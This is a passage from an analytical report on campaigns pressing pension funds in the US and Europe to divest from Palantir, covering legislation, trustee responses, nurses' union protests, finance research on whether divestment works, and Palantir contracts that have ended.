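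Some legislators want a similar law for companies like Palantir. Assemblywoman Annette Quijano said her bill, A2003, "would prohibit" pension investments in companies whose business infringes people's data privacy to determine their immigration status, according to InsiderNJ's *State Elected Officials Urge New Jersey Pension Funds to Divest*. The campaign group Break the Bonds NJ instead supports bills A2002 and S470. According to the group's post *ACTION ALERT* (mindyigreenspan, 2026), these bills "would authorize" the state to sell its shares in companies that collect personal data or carry out warrantless surveillance for the same purpose.

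Authorizing the director to sell Palantir shares would add little beyond some legal cover, because the director can already sell them and did so in the spring. Prohibiting the investment would settle the matter, but only if the ban applied to Palantir. The company could argue that it collects no data, because its customers gather the data and its software only organizes it. To be sure of covering Palantir, a legislature would need to base the definition on what the software does.

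InsiderNJ quoted several legislators who want the state to sell, including the Senate majority leader, M. Teresa Ruiz. They were responding to a report by the research group LittleSis, which concluded that the stake breaks the council's ESG policy. But under the policy, the council is supposed to consider responsible investment practices, and it could consider a company's human rights record and still keep the stock.

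Others have also made demands under the policy. Environmentalists used it in 2024 to ask the council to drop fossil fuel companies, and in 2025 a former mayor of Jersey City wanted the state to stop investing in Tesla.

The bills were still pending in November 2026. The Jersey City Council was due to vote on November 24 on a resolution supporting the Break the Bonds campaign, but no report of the result had appeared by early December. A city resolution would not bind the state fund.

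### New York

New York City's five pension systems held 2.57 million Palantir shares at the end of 2025, worth $457 million, according to Bloomberg's *New York's pension funds scrutinize Palantir over ICE contract*. The state's Common Retirement Fund held $437 million worth in September 2025. Each stake was about 0.15% of total assets.

City Comptroller Mark Levine wrote to Palantir board member Alexandra Schiff on February 4, 2026, calling for an independent review of the company's work for ICE and the Department of Homeland Security. He wrote that recent events had brought out "material reputational and human rights risks." Investors call a risk "material" when it is large enough to affect a company's value, so Levine was presenting the review as part of his job of protecting the funds. No report has surfaced of Palantir agreeing to the review or of the city funds announcing a sale.

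In October 2026, city workers won a concession from Levine on another investment, the funds' Israeli bonds, after pushing their unions to pass resolutions against Israeli investments, according to The Chief's *City workers push for full pension divestment from Israel*. The workers then pressed for full divestment from Israel, which would not necessarily include Palantir because it is an American company.

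The state comptroller runs the state fund. In the 2026 race for that office, Raj Goyle and Drew Warshaw, two challengers for the Democratic nomination, made Palantir an issue and both promised to sell the fund's shares. Goyle started a petition in January that drew attention to how fast the stake had grown. According to *Petition calls for pension divestment from Palantir* (2026), the fund had about 1.08 million shares at the end of March 2025 and more than twice as many six months later.

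The petition valued the March holding at $180 million, which is almost certainly too high. HoldingsIntel gives a price of $84.40 for that date, so the shares were worth about $91 million. Goyle's campaign probably used a more recent price and so understated how much the stake had grown in value.

The incumbent, Tom DiNapoli, had written to 22 companies with reported ICE contracts, including Palantir. His office told Sludge that it held Palantir only through index funds and that nobody had picked the stock. This does not fully explain the growth, because an index fund does not need to buy more shares of a company when the price rises. The shares it already holds become a larger part of the portfolio. New Jersey's share count rose only 11% over the same six months. New York may have moved money into its index funds from elsewhere, or one of its managers may have chosen to buy Palantir. The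 campaign implied the second when it ranked the stock among the fund's top "actively managed" positions.

DiNapoli's spokesperson called divestment "a last resort" that would need a financial case, and said selling over political beliefs would violate state retirement law. Goyle and Warshaw replied that the fund could switch to index funds without Palantir. That answers the practical objection, but a comptroller would still need a financial reason to make the switch.

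The Business and Human Rights Centre's *NY State Common Retirement Fund responds regarding its investment in Palantir* (2026) includes an extract from DiNapoli's January letter to the company. He wrote that companies involved in immigration enforcement may face legal, operational and reputational risks that hurt shareholders, and that they could lose contracts if policy changed. CWA District 1 cites much the same risks as grounds for selling. DiNapoli used them to justify asking questions, and he has not said how serious they would have to become before he sold.

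DiNapoli campaigned on his record and could cite the state fund's good returns. Shortly before the June primary, *NY Comptroller DiNapoli says he's running on his record* (Vielkind, 2026) reported that the fund had outperformed its peers. The comptroller's next term starts in January 2027, so any policy change resulting from the election would not have taken effect by early December.

### The Illinois State Board of Investment

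The Palestinian Community Network has protested at ISBI's meetings for two years, with no reported reply from the board. The network also objects to the board's Israeli bonds, according to Lamkin.

At the nurses' rally, Husam Marajda claimed that the board had tripled its money in Palantir since 2025. Lamkin's account of the network's own protest a month later includes neither that claim nor the size of the stake.

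Palantir's share price allows a rough check. The lowest price at the end of any quarter in 2025 was $84.40, and the highest since the start of 2026 was $187.05, at the end of September. Without buying shares between those dates, the board would have seen the value of its stake grow about 2.2 times. Tripling it would also have required about a third more shares. New York's fund more than doubled its share count in six months, so tripling is quite possible, but the only evidence so far is a spokesperson's claim. Lists of ISBI's holdings from the two years would confirm or disprove it.

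The board next meets on December 8, 2026, at 9 a.m., and protesters plan to gather outside at 8. A vote by that board to sell would be the most useful precedent the nurses could get, because the Cook County trustees could not dismiss it as the product of another state's law. Eight quarters of protest have brought no reported concession, so a vote to sell this month is unlikely.

### The Sludge survey

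Sludge's March 2026 survey suggests that New Jersey and New York are fairly typical. It used research from the Purge Palantir campaign and reported that around 30 state-level pension funds owned Palantir shares. The California Public Employees' Retirement System (CalPERS) had the largest stake, nearly $734 million, and the California State Teachers' Retirement System (CalSTRS) had nearly $624 million.

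Sludge asked eight funds how they reconciled their investment in Palantir with their policies on human rights and corporate governance. None said it was considering divestment or stepping up its review of Palantir, and only New York State's fund said it was in contact with the company. The replies are limited evidence of what the funds plan to do. CalPERS told Sludge that it generally does not comment on individual holdings or publicize its talks with companies, so it would probably have given the same answer even if it had been about to sell.

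CalPERS also said it takes an index-oriented approach, investing in the whole stock market. In an August 2025 document, it had argued that divestment makes a portfolio less diversified and loses money. That objection is reasonable for excluding whole industries, but leaving out one company that makes up 0.13% of the fund would barely affect its diversification.

Both California funds have sold stocks after public controversy. CalSTRS dropped the private prison companies GEO Group and CoreCivic in 2018 after a narrow vote. CalPERS sold its shares in the same two companies in 2019, when both stocks were trading more than 35% below their highs of the past year. It told Fortune (2019) that the sale was part of an effort to reduce risk and reach a 7% annual return, and that it had not turned against the industry. The financial case for selling is much easier to make for a stock that has been losing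 money than for Palantir, which had more than doubled in each of the three years before the survey.

State legislators may be a better target for campaigners than pension staff. In Maine, citizens spoke for five hours about a bill to make the state's pension system sell its investments in Palantir and other companies accused of human rights violations, Sludge reported.

### The investors that sold

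Storebrand Asset Management, a Norwegian firm that invests for pension savers and other clients, sold its Palantir shares in 2024. Its stated reason was that Palantir sold products and services to Israel "for use in occupied Palestinian territories," according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *Investor pressure on Palantir builds*. The sale came before ICE ordered ImmigrationOS, so it supports the nurses' complaint about the Israeli military but not the one about immigration.

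ABP, the Dutch pension fund for civil servants, held €825 million of Palantir in the autumn of 2025, more than CalPERS had in Sludge's survey, and had sold the shares by the start of April 2026. NL Times reported the holding and the sale in *Dutch pension fund divests from Palantir citing social responsibility* (2026), relying on the Dutch newspaper Financieele Dagblad.

ABP's spokesperson said that the fund could not comment on individual companies, although the title suggests that ABP gave social responsibility as its reason. The spokesperson then said that the fund generally makes decisions by weighing "risks, costs, and how sustainable and responsible an investment is." Three of those criteria could justify selling Palantir, and ABP did not say which of them had. Palantir's share price also fell by about a fifth between the end of September and the end of March, so ABP could have sold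 for purely financial reasons.

Campaigners can therefore say that ABP, Europe's best-known seller, sold its Palantir shares while the company was under heavy criticism, but not that it sold because of ICE or Gaza. ABP's silence may appeal to trustees who want to sell quietly, but an American public board would find it harder to copy because its members usually have to vote in public and explain their decisions.

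Cardano, an investment manager with pension fund clients, told the Business and Human Rights Centre in May 2026 that it was reclassifying some companies under its sustainability framework. Its Palantir holding had shrunk by almost 5.9 million shares, or 89.4%, in the first three months of the year. The Centre also lists the Belgian firms KBC, Degroof Petercam and Argenta, which reportedly removed Palantir from some or all of their funds in March.

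### Norway and the June 2026 shareholder vote

Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, kept its Palantir shares and used its votes. In June 2026, Palantir's shareholders rejected three proposals from critics of the company. The Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) wanted an independent report on how Palantir checks its defense products for human rights risks, the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace wanted Palantir to publish a human rights impact assessment, and New York State's pension fund wanted regular reports on the company's political spending. Norges Bank Investment Management supported two of the proposals, including the impact assessment, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre.

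The Sisters asked the board to examine the "actual and potential human rights impacts" of using Palantir's products and to publish the results. They pointed out that Palantir says its policy follows the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, but does not disclose whether it carries out such assessments. Their proposal won 12.47% of the votes, according to PRI's *Human Rights Impact Assessment at Palantir Technologies*, a page in an investor network's database of shareholder proposals.

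That result looks less weak given how much control three of the company's founders have. Special shares give Alex Karp, Peter Thiel and Stephen Cohen 49.999999% of the voting power, according to Sludge. If they used all of it against the proposal, about a quarter of the other votes were in favor.

The same arithmetic weakens the case for engagement. When the founders oppose a proposal, it can pass only if virtually every other shareholder votes for it, which would be almost impossible for New York or Norway to arrange, let alone Cook County. Shareholders can still embarrass Palantir's board with a vote, and they can get meetings and letters, as DiNapoli did. But New York State has tried a letter, talks and a shareholder proposal, and it has not said what else it will try before its last resort.

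### Islington and Hackney

The London borough of Islington consulted the members of its pension fund, which none of the American funds is reported to have done. The fund had about £1.4 million in Palantir, or 0.06% of its £2.2 billion. The local branch of the union Unison and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign had been pressing it to sell investments linked to Israel's war in Gaza, according to Jewish News' *Islington Council pressing ahead with controversial pension fund divestment plan*.

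English council funds can take non-financial reasons into account if the decision does not involve a "significant risk of financial detriment" and there is good reason to think that members would support it, as Islington Council (2026) explained in a letter to members in May. The council thought a sale would easily meet the first condition because the stake was so small. It commissioned a survey to test the second.

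The council's fund already excludes weapons manufacturers, and the pensions committee reasoned that Palantir should count as something similar because its software has "significant weapons applications". The committee also told members that Palantir gets around half of its revenue from the military, which appears to be wrong. By AFSC's figures, government customers of every kind, including health services and immigration agencies, provided about 54% in 2025. The committee did promise to check the facts about Palantir's work before selling.

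At least 80% of those who answered Islington council's survey of pension fund members agreed with each of its three proposals, one of which was to sell Palantir shares. But only 1,343 of about 22,000 members (6.1%) replied, according to *Islington pension fund members back divestment proposals* (Eichler, 2026), so the supporters who answered could be as few as 5% of the membership. The true level of support is uncertain because people with strong views are more likely to fill in a survey about divestment.

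The group UK Lawyers for Israel called the survey misleading and warned the council that a sale would breach its legal duties. One of its complaints was that the council mentioned Palantir's role in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians but not its contracts with the British and Ukrainian armed forces. The group read this as a "dog-whistle" to antisemites. That is a stretch, because the council was explaining why it objected to the company. But members did see mainly the committee's side of the argument.

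Islington council's pensions chair, Paul Convery, said in September that the chance of a lawsuit was "quite high" and that he expected a final decision in December or early 2027 (Reid, 2026, *Town Hall braced for legal challenge on pensions*). The council had announced its plans in 2024 and halted an earlier version that year after legal reviews. The national government has also warned councils to stay out of foreign conflicts.

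Even a yes vote might not remove Palantir. Islington plans to move its money into an ethical fund from London CIV, the company that pools investments for London's councils. That fund will exclude weapons companies and those on a United Nations list. In its letter, Islington says Palantir is not a weapons manufacturer "as such" and discusses it separately from the companies on the UN list. The council would need to make sure London CIV's definition of a weapons company covered Palantir.

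Neighboring Hackney shows how much the pool can limit a council. The Green Party won control there in May 2026 after campaigning to "divest now," and its new mayor, Zoë Garbett, had named Palantir as a company people did not want their money in. In late September, the Green chair of the pensions committee could say only that the council had taken "some big steps in terms of looking into this" (Steen, 2026, *Hackney Greens warned about 'political' actions on pensions fund*).

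Under the previous Labour administration, Hackney had received advice that leaving its pooled fund for a customized one would cost more than £2.1 million in the first year and £10 million over five years. The council's estimates of its holdings in companies linked to the occupied territories ranged from £1.9 million to £3.5 million. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign, which counts more companies, put the figure at £106 million. London CIV says it needs a "critical mass" of councils before it introduces ethical exclusions. Cook County's index shares are probably in separate accounts, so its trustees should be able to avoid most of this expense.

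A survey like Islington's would still be useful in Chicago, because the nurses' union represents only some of the county fund's members and nobody has published evidence of what the rest think. Illinois law has no equivalent of the English test, so a large majority in favor of selling would not by itself allow the trustees to sell, but it would answer the objection that they were acting on the views of a few activists.

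### Law, governance or politics?

| Investor | Palantir stake | Who raised the issue | Answer | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | $138 million (end of 2025) | Immigrant and Palestinian groups, legislators, a union | Council promised to think about it | Still held $132 million in September; bills pending in November |
| New York City | $457 million (end of 2025) | The comptroller | Asked Palantir for an independent review | No sale reported |
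| New York State | $437 million (September 2025) | Candidates for comptroller | Divestment is "a last resort" | No sale reported |
| Illinois State Board of Investment | Not reported | Palestinian Community Network | None reported | Next meeting on December 8 |
| Storebrand | Not reported | Not reported | Objected to sales to Israel for use in occupied territory | Sold in 2024 |
| ABP | €825 million (autumn 2025) | Not reported | Gave only its general criteria | Sold by April 2026 |
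| Norway's sovereign fund | Not reported | Religious and pension investors, through proposals | Voted for a human rights assessment | Still an investor at the June vote |
| Islington | £1.4 million (May 2026) | A union branch and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign | Proposed a sale and surveyed members | Decision due in December or early 2027 |

Sludge found that American funds generally cite fiduciary duty when public employees ask them to sell Palantir. But CalPERS, CalSTRS and New Jersey all sold private prison investments while they had that duty. Islington's rules openly allow ethical reasons for selling, yet after more than two years it has not sold Palantir. The law clearly affects what trustees can say about a sale, but it is less clear that it decides whether they sell, except where legislators order them to, as New Jersey's did over Russia and Iran.

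Political support has been a poor predictor of whether a fund sells. It mostly seems to determine whether a fund has to discuss Palantir. New Jersey's campaign had the backing of the Senate majority leader and a member of Congress, and Hackney's had the backing of the council's ruling party, but neither place had sold by the autumn.

Governance, meaning who makes the decision and under what rules, is the explanation that best fits these cases. Storebrand and Cardano are professional managers who could apply their existing standards to Palantir. In New Jersey, the council makes policy and the director picks stocks, so each can leave the decision to the other. Hackney's councillors want to sell but don't control the pool.

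This explanation rests on only a handful of cases, and ABP, the biggest seller, may have sold for financial reasons. European managers may also have ethical standards because their clients and governments wanted them, in which case the political influence came years earlier. The stock's price probably matters as much as any of the three. Trustees found it easy to give up GEO Group when the stock was small and falling, but Palantir has been neither small nor falling for most of the past three years.

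If governance is the main obstacle, the Cook County nurses are in a better position than most. Their board has sole authority over the fund, and workers and retirees elect most of its members. But the board has no rule that Palantir clearly breaks, such as Islington's exclusion of weapons makers. New Jersey could soon be a fairer test of how much the law matters. If legislators there pass a ban that covers Palantir, the same director will have to sell a stock that he kept through more than a year of protests.

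## The pension demand in the union's campaign against Palantir

National Nurses United was slow to bring pension funds into its campaign against Palantir. For most of 2026 it pressured hospitals that buy the company's software and politicians who take money from its executives. No report describes the nurses demanding that any pension board other than Cook County's sell its Palantir shares.

### Hospitals and politicians

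The campaign began over immigration enforcement. National Nurses United and two Bay Area groups, Silicon Valley Rising Action and Bay Resistance, called a candlelight vigil titled "ICE kills, Palantir profits" for February 5 in a Palo Alto park. Twelve days earlier, federal agents in Minneapolis had shot and killed Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse.

The union then turned to hospitals. National Nurses United said nurses planned to hand out flyers about HCA's business with Palantir on April 18 at a gala in Nashville, at an art museum named for the family behind HCA. In July, nurses rallied in Maine against MaineHealth's contract with Palantir. Hospitals are a natural target for a nurses' union because its members work there and it bargains with the management. A hospital can also reduce Palantir's revenue by canceling its contract, which a pension fund can't do by selling shares.

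The union turned to Representative Wesley Bell of Missouri in June and to Senator Dick Durbin in July. On July 15, nurses protested at Durbin's Chicago home because he had received more than $14,000 in donations from Palantir executives. They wanted him to give the money to immigrant rights groups and refuse any more, according to National Nurses United's *Nurses, constituents demand Sen. Durbin return donations from Palantir*. Durbin was retiring from the Senate in January 2027, so he had no future campaign to fund and little to lose by agreeing. No public reply from him has surfaced.

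Seventeen other politicians, all Democrats, gave away, returned or promised to refuse such money between December 2025 and September 2026, according to AFSC's *Purge Palantir*, a list of the movement's "activism wins." Bell and Durbin had probably not agreed to do so by November, since the list omits them but includes a donation as small as $500.

The case that most clearly matches the nurses' own work is that of Representative Sara Jacobs of California. National Nurses United announced that nurses and a San Diego community group had publicly asked her to reject Palantir. In September she told AFSC that she had passed the money on to a local workers' rights group. AFSC's account does not mention the nurses, so someone else may have persuaded her.

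The amounts are small. The exact or minimum figures that AFSC gives for five of the politicians add up to about $145,000. Politicians give up very little by refusing the money, and a promise about donations does not commit them to vote against a Palantir contract. The pledges are better evidence about the company's reputation, since at least 17 Democrats decided they would rather not have its executives as donors.

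### Eight cities on August 27

The protests on August 27 were the union's largest coordinated action against Palantir, with different kinds of targets in several cities. In Asheville, nurses protested over an HCA hospital. In Palo Alto, they went to what Cathy Kennedy, one of the union's presidents, called Palantir's headquarters, although the company had moved its head office to Denver in 2020. Kennedy told the broadcaster Sonali Kolhatkar that two busloads of nurses came from Sacramento to join others from Oakland and San Francisco, and that they carried huge Band-Aids with slogans against the company. In Washington, the speakers included April Ma of a UE local.

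In Austin, dozens of people blocked lanes of South Congress Avenue outside the venture capital firm 8VC, according to KWBU's *Nurses in Austin join nationwide protest against AI firm Palantir's role* (2026). They chose the firm because its co-founder Joe Lonsdale also co-founded Palantir. Another 8VC founder, Jake Medwell, came out after the speeches and told the protesters to do their research. He said the firm "has nothing to do with Palantir," except that one of his partners happened to start Palantir years ago.

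The Chicago nurses had a firmer connection to Palantir because, according to the union, the Cook County pension fund owned shares in the company. Cook County Health has no known contract with Palantir, so the fund may also have been the nurses' best target.

The pension demand was probably a local addition to the day of action, since National Nurses United left it out of its national releases. Medicare4All's sign-up page, *Join union nurses’ Palantir Out Day of Action in Washington D.C*, named only hospitals, elected officials and "our government." But Fox 32 Chicago, which got its information from the union, reported that nurses across the country were calling on hospitals, elected officials and pension funds. The union's Chicago organizers most likely added pension funds to that list.

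In National Nurses United's release after the protests, only Kenny Morris, a campaigns strategist at the union's ally AFSC, mentioned investments. He said that Palantir had no place in "our hospitals, our utilities, our investments, or our government." Jamie Brown, another of the union's presidents, spoke about public resources and health care cuts but not pensions.

### The week of action from September 28

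By September 11 the union had widened its national demand. It announced a global week of action to push all public institutions to end their contracts with Palantir and divest from it, according to *Nurses Across US Demand Hospitals Cut Ties With Palantir* (Akram-Boshar, 2026), an article on the left-wing news site Truthout. The new demand covered the Cook County Pension Fund because it is a public institution.

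That wording is Akram-Boshar's paraphrase, and campaigners sometimes use "divest" to mean cutting any kind of tie. Here it probably means selling shares, since she lists it separately from ending contracts. It is less clear whether the Chicago rally prompted the change. The timing fits, but the union was also working closely with groups that already wanted investors to sell.

The union coordinated the week with health workers in Britain, where Palantir runs a data platform for the National Health Service (NHS). British health workers had started campaigning against the company earlier. Health Workers for a Free Palestine picketed it in London in December 2023, and the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, passed a resolution in June 2025 condemning Palantir's role in managing the country's medical data.

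The week's main American event was a march in San Francisco on September 30. The union's California affiliate was holding its annual convention in the city, and its president, Michelle Gutierrez Vo, estimated that 1,500 people marched, nearly everyone at the convention. Gazetteer SF put the crowd in the hundreds. The marchers walked with a police escort from the convention hotel to the local ICE headquarters, behind a truck with the sign "Palantir tracks, ICE attacks!" The turnout shows that the union's most active members support the campaign, though already being in town made it easier for them to march.

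The marchers wanted their hospitals to drop Palantir. They talked to Gazetteer SF about staffing, infection rooms and patients' data, and its report does not mention pensions. California would have been a good place to raise the pension demand, because CalPERS, the state's public employee pension fund, had a stake in Palantir about 26 times the size of Cook County's, according to Sludge's March survey. If the union had adopted divestment as a national demand, it was not yet using its largest crowds to press for it.

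### The Purge Palantir coalition

The nurses rely on the Purge Palantir coalition for much of their research. The total for Durbin's donations came from the coalition's "Palantir Payroll" tracker. Sludge used the coalition's data on pension funds, and AFSC's records request exposed the contract at New York City's public hospitals. The $28 million figure could also have come from the coalition, which was already tracking what public funds owned.

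In return, the union brings members who work in hospitals and whom the public tends to like. "Everyone trusts a nurse," Kennedy told Kolhatkar. The union can also draw crowds onto the streets of eight cities on the same day, which would be difficult for a research group.

The union described its August 27 partners as "Purge Palantir allies" but did not make clear whether it had formally joined the coalition. The release quotes people from AFSC, the immigrant rights group Mijente, CodePink, Jewish Voice for Peace and the US Campaign for Palestinian Rights. Three of the five talked about Gaza, and two called the war there a genocide.

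This breadth probably made the rallies bigger, but it may make the trustees harder to persuade. A trustee who worries about patients' data might not want to take a position on Gaza, and many of the fund's members might not either. The Chicago nurses could have asked the board to look only at ICE's use of Medicaid records, where their evidence is strongest, but their allies would then have had less reason to turn up.

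### What happens to Palantir when a fund sells

When a pension fund sells its Palantir shares, another investor buys them, so the sale can hurt Palantir's finances only by lowering the share price. If enough investors refuse to own a stock, its price falls until the remaining investors are willing to hold all of it. The company must then sell a larger stake to raise the same sum from new investors, which means its cost of capital has risen. If that cost rises far enough, the company will drop some of its plans.

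Two finance professors, Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen, estimated the size of this effect in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021). In their model, it depends on how much of the world's invested money the boycotting investors hold, how large the targeted companies are, and how closely those companies' returns follow the rest of the market. The effect is smaller when returns follow the market closely, because investors can easily replace one stock with a similar one, so a small discount is enough to attract new buyers.

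Berk and van Binsbergen concluded that ethical investors were far too few to change what companies do. Boycotters would need to control more than 80% of all investable wealth to raise the targets' cost of capital by one percentage point. They also looked at companies that joined or left an ethical stock index, and could not detect any effect on those companies' cost of capital.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for Palantir. In a simple version of the model, a boycott raises the yearly return that other investors demand by about *a* × *v* × *w* × *k*/(1 − *k*). Here *a* measures how much investors dislike risk, *v* is the variance of the part of the stock's returns unrelated to the market, *w* is the company's share of the market, and *k* is the share of all investors' money held by those boycotting the stock.

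Suppose that investors with a tenth of all the money refuse to own Palantir (*k* = 0.1), and that the company makes up 0.6% of the market (*w* = 0.006). If its company-specific returns have a standard deviation of 50% a year, *v* is 0.25, and 2 is a reasonable value for *a*. The return that Palantir's projects must earn then rises by 0.03 percentage points a year. A project that had to earn 10% would now have to earn 10.03%, a difference too small for the company to notice. Even if investors with half of all the money joined the boycott, the increase would be only 0.3 points.

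The Cook County fund holds far less than a tenth of the market. Palantir was worth $316 billion in April 2026, according to a Fortune headline, so the fund's $28 million would be about 0.009% of the company. The index fund company Vanguard increased its Palantir holding by 0.7% in the last quarter of 2025, according to MarketBeat. That increase was worth about $266 million, more than nine times what the nurses want the county to sell. Activists in Minneapolis are targeting a much larger investor, the Swiss National Bank, which holds an estimated $1.1 billion in Palantir, or about 0.35% of the company, the Business and Human Rights Centre reports.

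Soros Fund Management had already sold a Palantir stake worth around $500 million by March 2021 because it disagreed with the company's business practices, according to AFSC. Between the spring of 2024 and the end of September 2026, Palantir's share price rose more than sevenfold. The company is profitable, so it does not need to sell new shares to keep operating. A lower share price would still hurt it somewhat, because it pays its staff partly in stock.

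The best-known historical test is the boycott of apartheid South Africa. In *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (1999), Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan examined how share prices moved when pension funds announced divestment, legislators passed sanctions and companies pulled out. They found little discernible effect on either companies with business in South Africa or the country's own financial markets.

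One of their explanations was that South Africa provided only a small part of these companies' business. ICE also provides only a small part of Palantir's business, so investors have little reason to mark down Palantir's shares because it keeps the work.

Some research does find evidence that a company's share price stays lower when large investors avoid it. *The Price of Sin* (2009), by Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk, found that pension funds and similar institutions own less of alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies than of comparable ones. Those stocks returned roughly 3% a year more than their peers, as one would expect if long neglect had kept their prices low. Other researchers attribute the difference to the companies' high profits. Palantir is in a very different position, since even the unions that want funds to sell its shares complain that they are too expensive.

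The finding is also awkward for trustees. Divestment costs a pension fund almost nothing as long as it doesn't lower the share price. If a boycott did make Palantir's shares cheap, whoever bought them would earn the higher returns, and members of the funds that had sold would miss out.

### Stigma and political pressure

Most supporters of divestment would accept much of this, because they aim to make Palantir so embarrassing to deal with that customers, job applicants and politicians avoid it.

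The usual evidence for this is *Stranded Assets and the Fossil Fuel Divestment Campaign* (2013), in which Atif Ansar, Ben Caldecott and James Tilbury of Oxford University reviewed earlier campaigns against targets such as tobacco and companies working in Sudan. They expected the direct financial effects to be small, but found that restrictive laws had followed almost every campaign. South Africa fits this pattern because Congress imposed sanctions in 1986 over President Reagan's veto. The boycott may therefore have worked politically even though share prices hardly moved.

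It is hard to know how much credit the campaigns deserve, because the public anger that makes a university sell its shares also makes legislators pass laws, and the legislators might have acted without any divestment. Researchers are also more likely to study the campaigns that became famous. And Congress was acting against a foreign government in 1986, whereas stopping the work that the nurses object to would require it to restrict what American government agencies buy.

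Palantir's critics have been trying to stigmatize the company since at least 2019. A conference of privacy scholars dropped it as a sponsor that June because of its work for ICE, and 60 of its employees signed a petition against that work in August. AFSC reports that by October 2021, five leading universities had removed it as a sponsor of their computer science and engineering departments, after more than 1,200 students pledged not to work there. Palantir kept ICE as a customer throughout, and ICE ordered ImmigrationOS from it in 2025. Investors do not seem worried, since the shares rose sharply during the summer when nurses protested in eight cities.

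The pension demand could still help the union organize, because it gives county nurses a local board to petition, with meetings they can attend and elections they can vote in. But no report from the three months after the rally mentions a petition to the trustees or a nurse running for the board.

The publicity that campaigners need from a sale could also put the trustees at risk. A sale stigmatizes Palantir only if the public hears about it and sees it as a judgment on the company. But the more openly the trustees condemned Palantir, the harder it would be for them to argue that they had acted solely for the members' benefit. If they quietly switched to an index without Palantir, the nurses would get the sale they asked for but very little publicity.

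A church has more freedom to divest than a pension fund does. In June 2026 the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) voted unanimously to sell its shares in Palantir and GE Aerospace, worth about $2.5 million. It had been in talks with the companies since 2024 and saw no indication that Palantir would change its position. AFSC calls it the first US church to successfully target Palantir for divestment. The stake was less than a tenth of Cook County's, so even a small shareholder can protest this way.

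### Contracts that ended

Losing a customer hurts Palantir more directly than having a shareholder sell, and AFSC lists several customers that have decided to leave. New York City's public hospitals said in March 2026 that they would not renew their contract, a month after the public learned of the contract. The Australian supermarket chain Coles also decided not to renew in September, and the Australian bank Westpac confirmed in November that it would end its contract.

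The hospital case is the most convincing, because the decision came so soon after the contract became public. In other cases, the customer may have had several reasons. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, blocked a £50 million police contract in May over a breach of procurement rules, although his spokesperson also mentioned the city's values. Palantir is suing over the decision.

AFSC writes that Chicago Mayor Johnson's team cited Palantir as a company that his August order would keep out of city contracts. This claim needs more caution because, as local reporters described the order, working for ICE would not be enough to disqualify a company.

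The biggest item is AFSC's report that the UK government will end Palantir's contract with the NHS in 2029, after years of organizing by health workers and patients. This is true, but the same announcement extended the contract by two years. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that health minister James Frith told members of Parliament about both decisions on November 16. He called the extension "a bridge, not the destination."

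The contract began in March 2024 and could have lasted seven years, according to NHS England's *Contract explainer*. Ministers could have left when the initial term ended in early 2027, and were under growing pressure to do so, according to BNN Bloomberg's *UK reviewing Palantir’s NHS contract amid pressure to use break clause* (2026). They chose instead to end the contract in March 2029, two years after that first opportunity and two years before the full term would have ended. The full seven years were worth up to £330 million, so two years would be worth about £94 million if the spending were even.

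British campaigners disagree about whether they won. Good Law Project claimed victory in the headline of *WIN* (2026). The No Palantir in the NHS coalition complained in Just Treatment's *FDP contract will end, but government refuses to kick Palantir out* (2026) that the company could stay on. The legal campaign group Foxglove took a similar view. According to Hegarty's *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (2026), Palantir's chief lobbyist had emailed members of Parliament about using the extra time to prepare for future contracts. Palantir called the decision "good news for patients and for the NHS." Frith did not say whether the company could bid for the next contract.

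The nurses' complaints about ICE and Gaza were part of the British argument, but Frith's stated reason was that the NHS should not depend too heavily on one supplier. A week before the announcement, Marsden (2026) reported in *Palantir’s controversial NHS contract* that doctors and members of Parliament also doubted the platform was good value. By then NHS England had conceded that it could not show the platform had caused the reported improvements, because it had not controlled for other factors, according to Health Tech World's *MPs urge health minister to drop Palantir data platform*. Foxglove's campaign began in 2020. The American nurses joined in about seven weeks before the decision, so they can't take much credit for it. There is no sign that any pension fund's sale of shares influenced the ministers.

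The 2029 date could also slip. The government plans to start looking for a new supplier in the second half of 2027 and expects the search to take 18 months, so it would finish between January and June 2029. If the search starts later than September 2027, Palantir's contract will run out before the government has chosen a replacement. Even with an earlier start, a new supplier would have only a few weeks or months to move hospitals onto its system, and ministers might have to extend Palantir's contract again.
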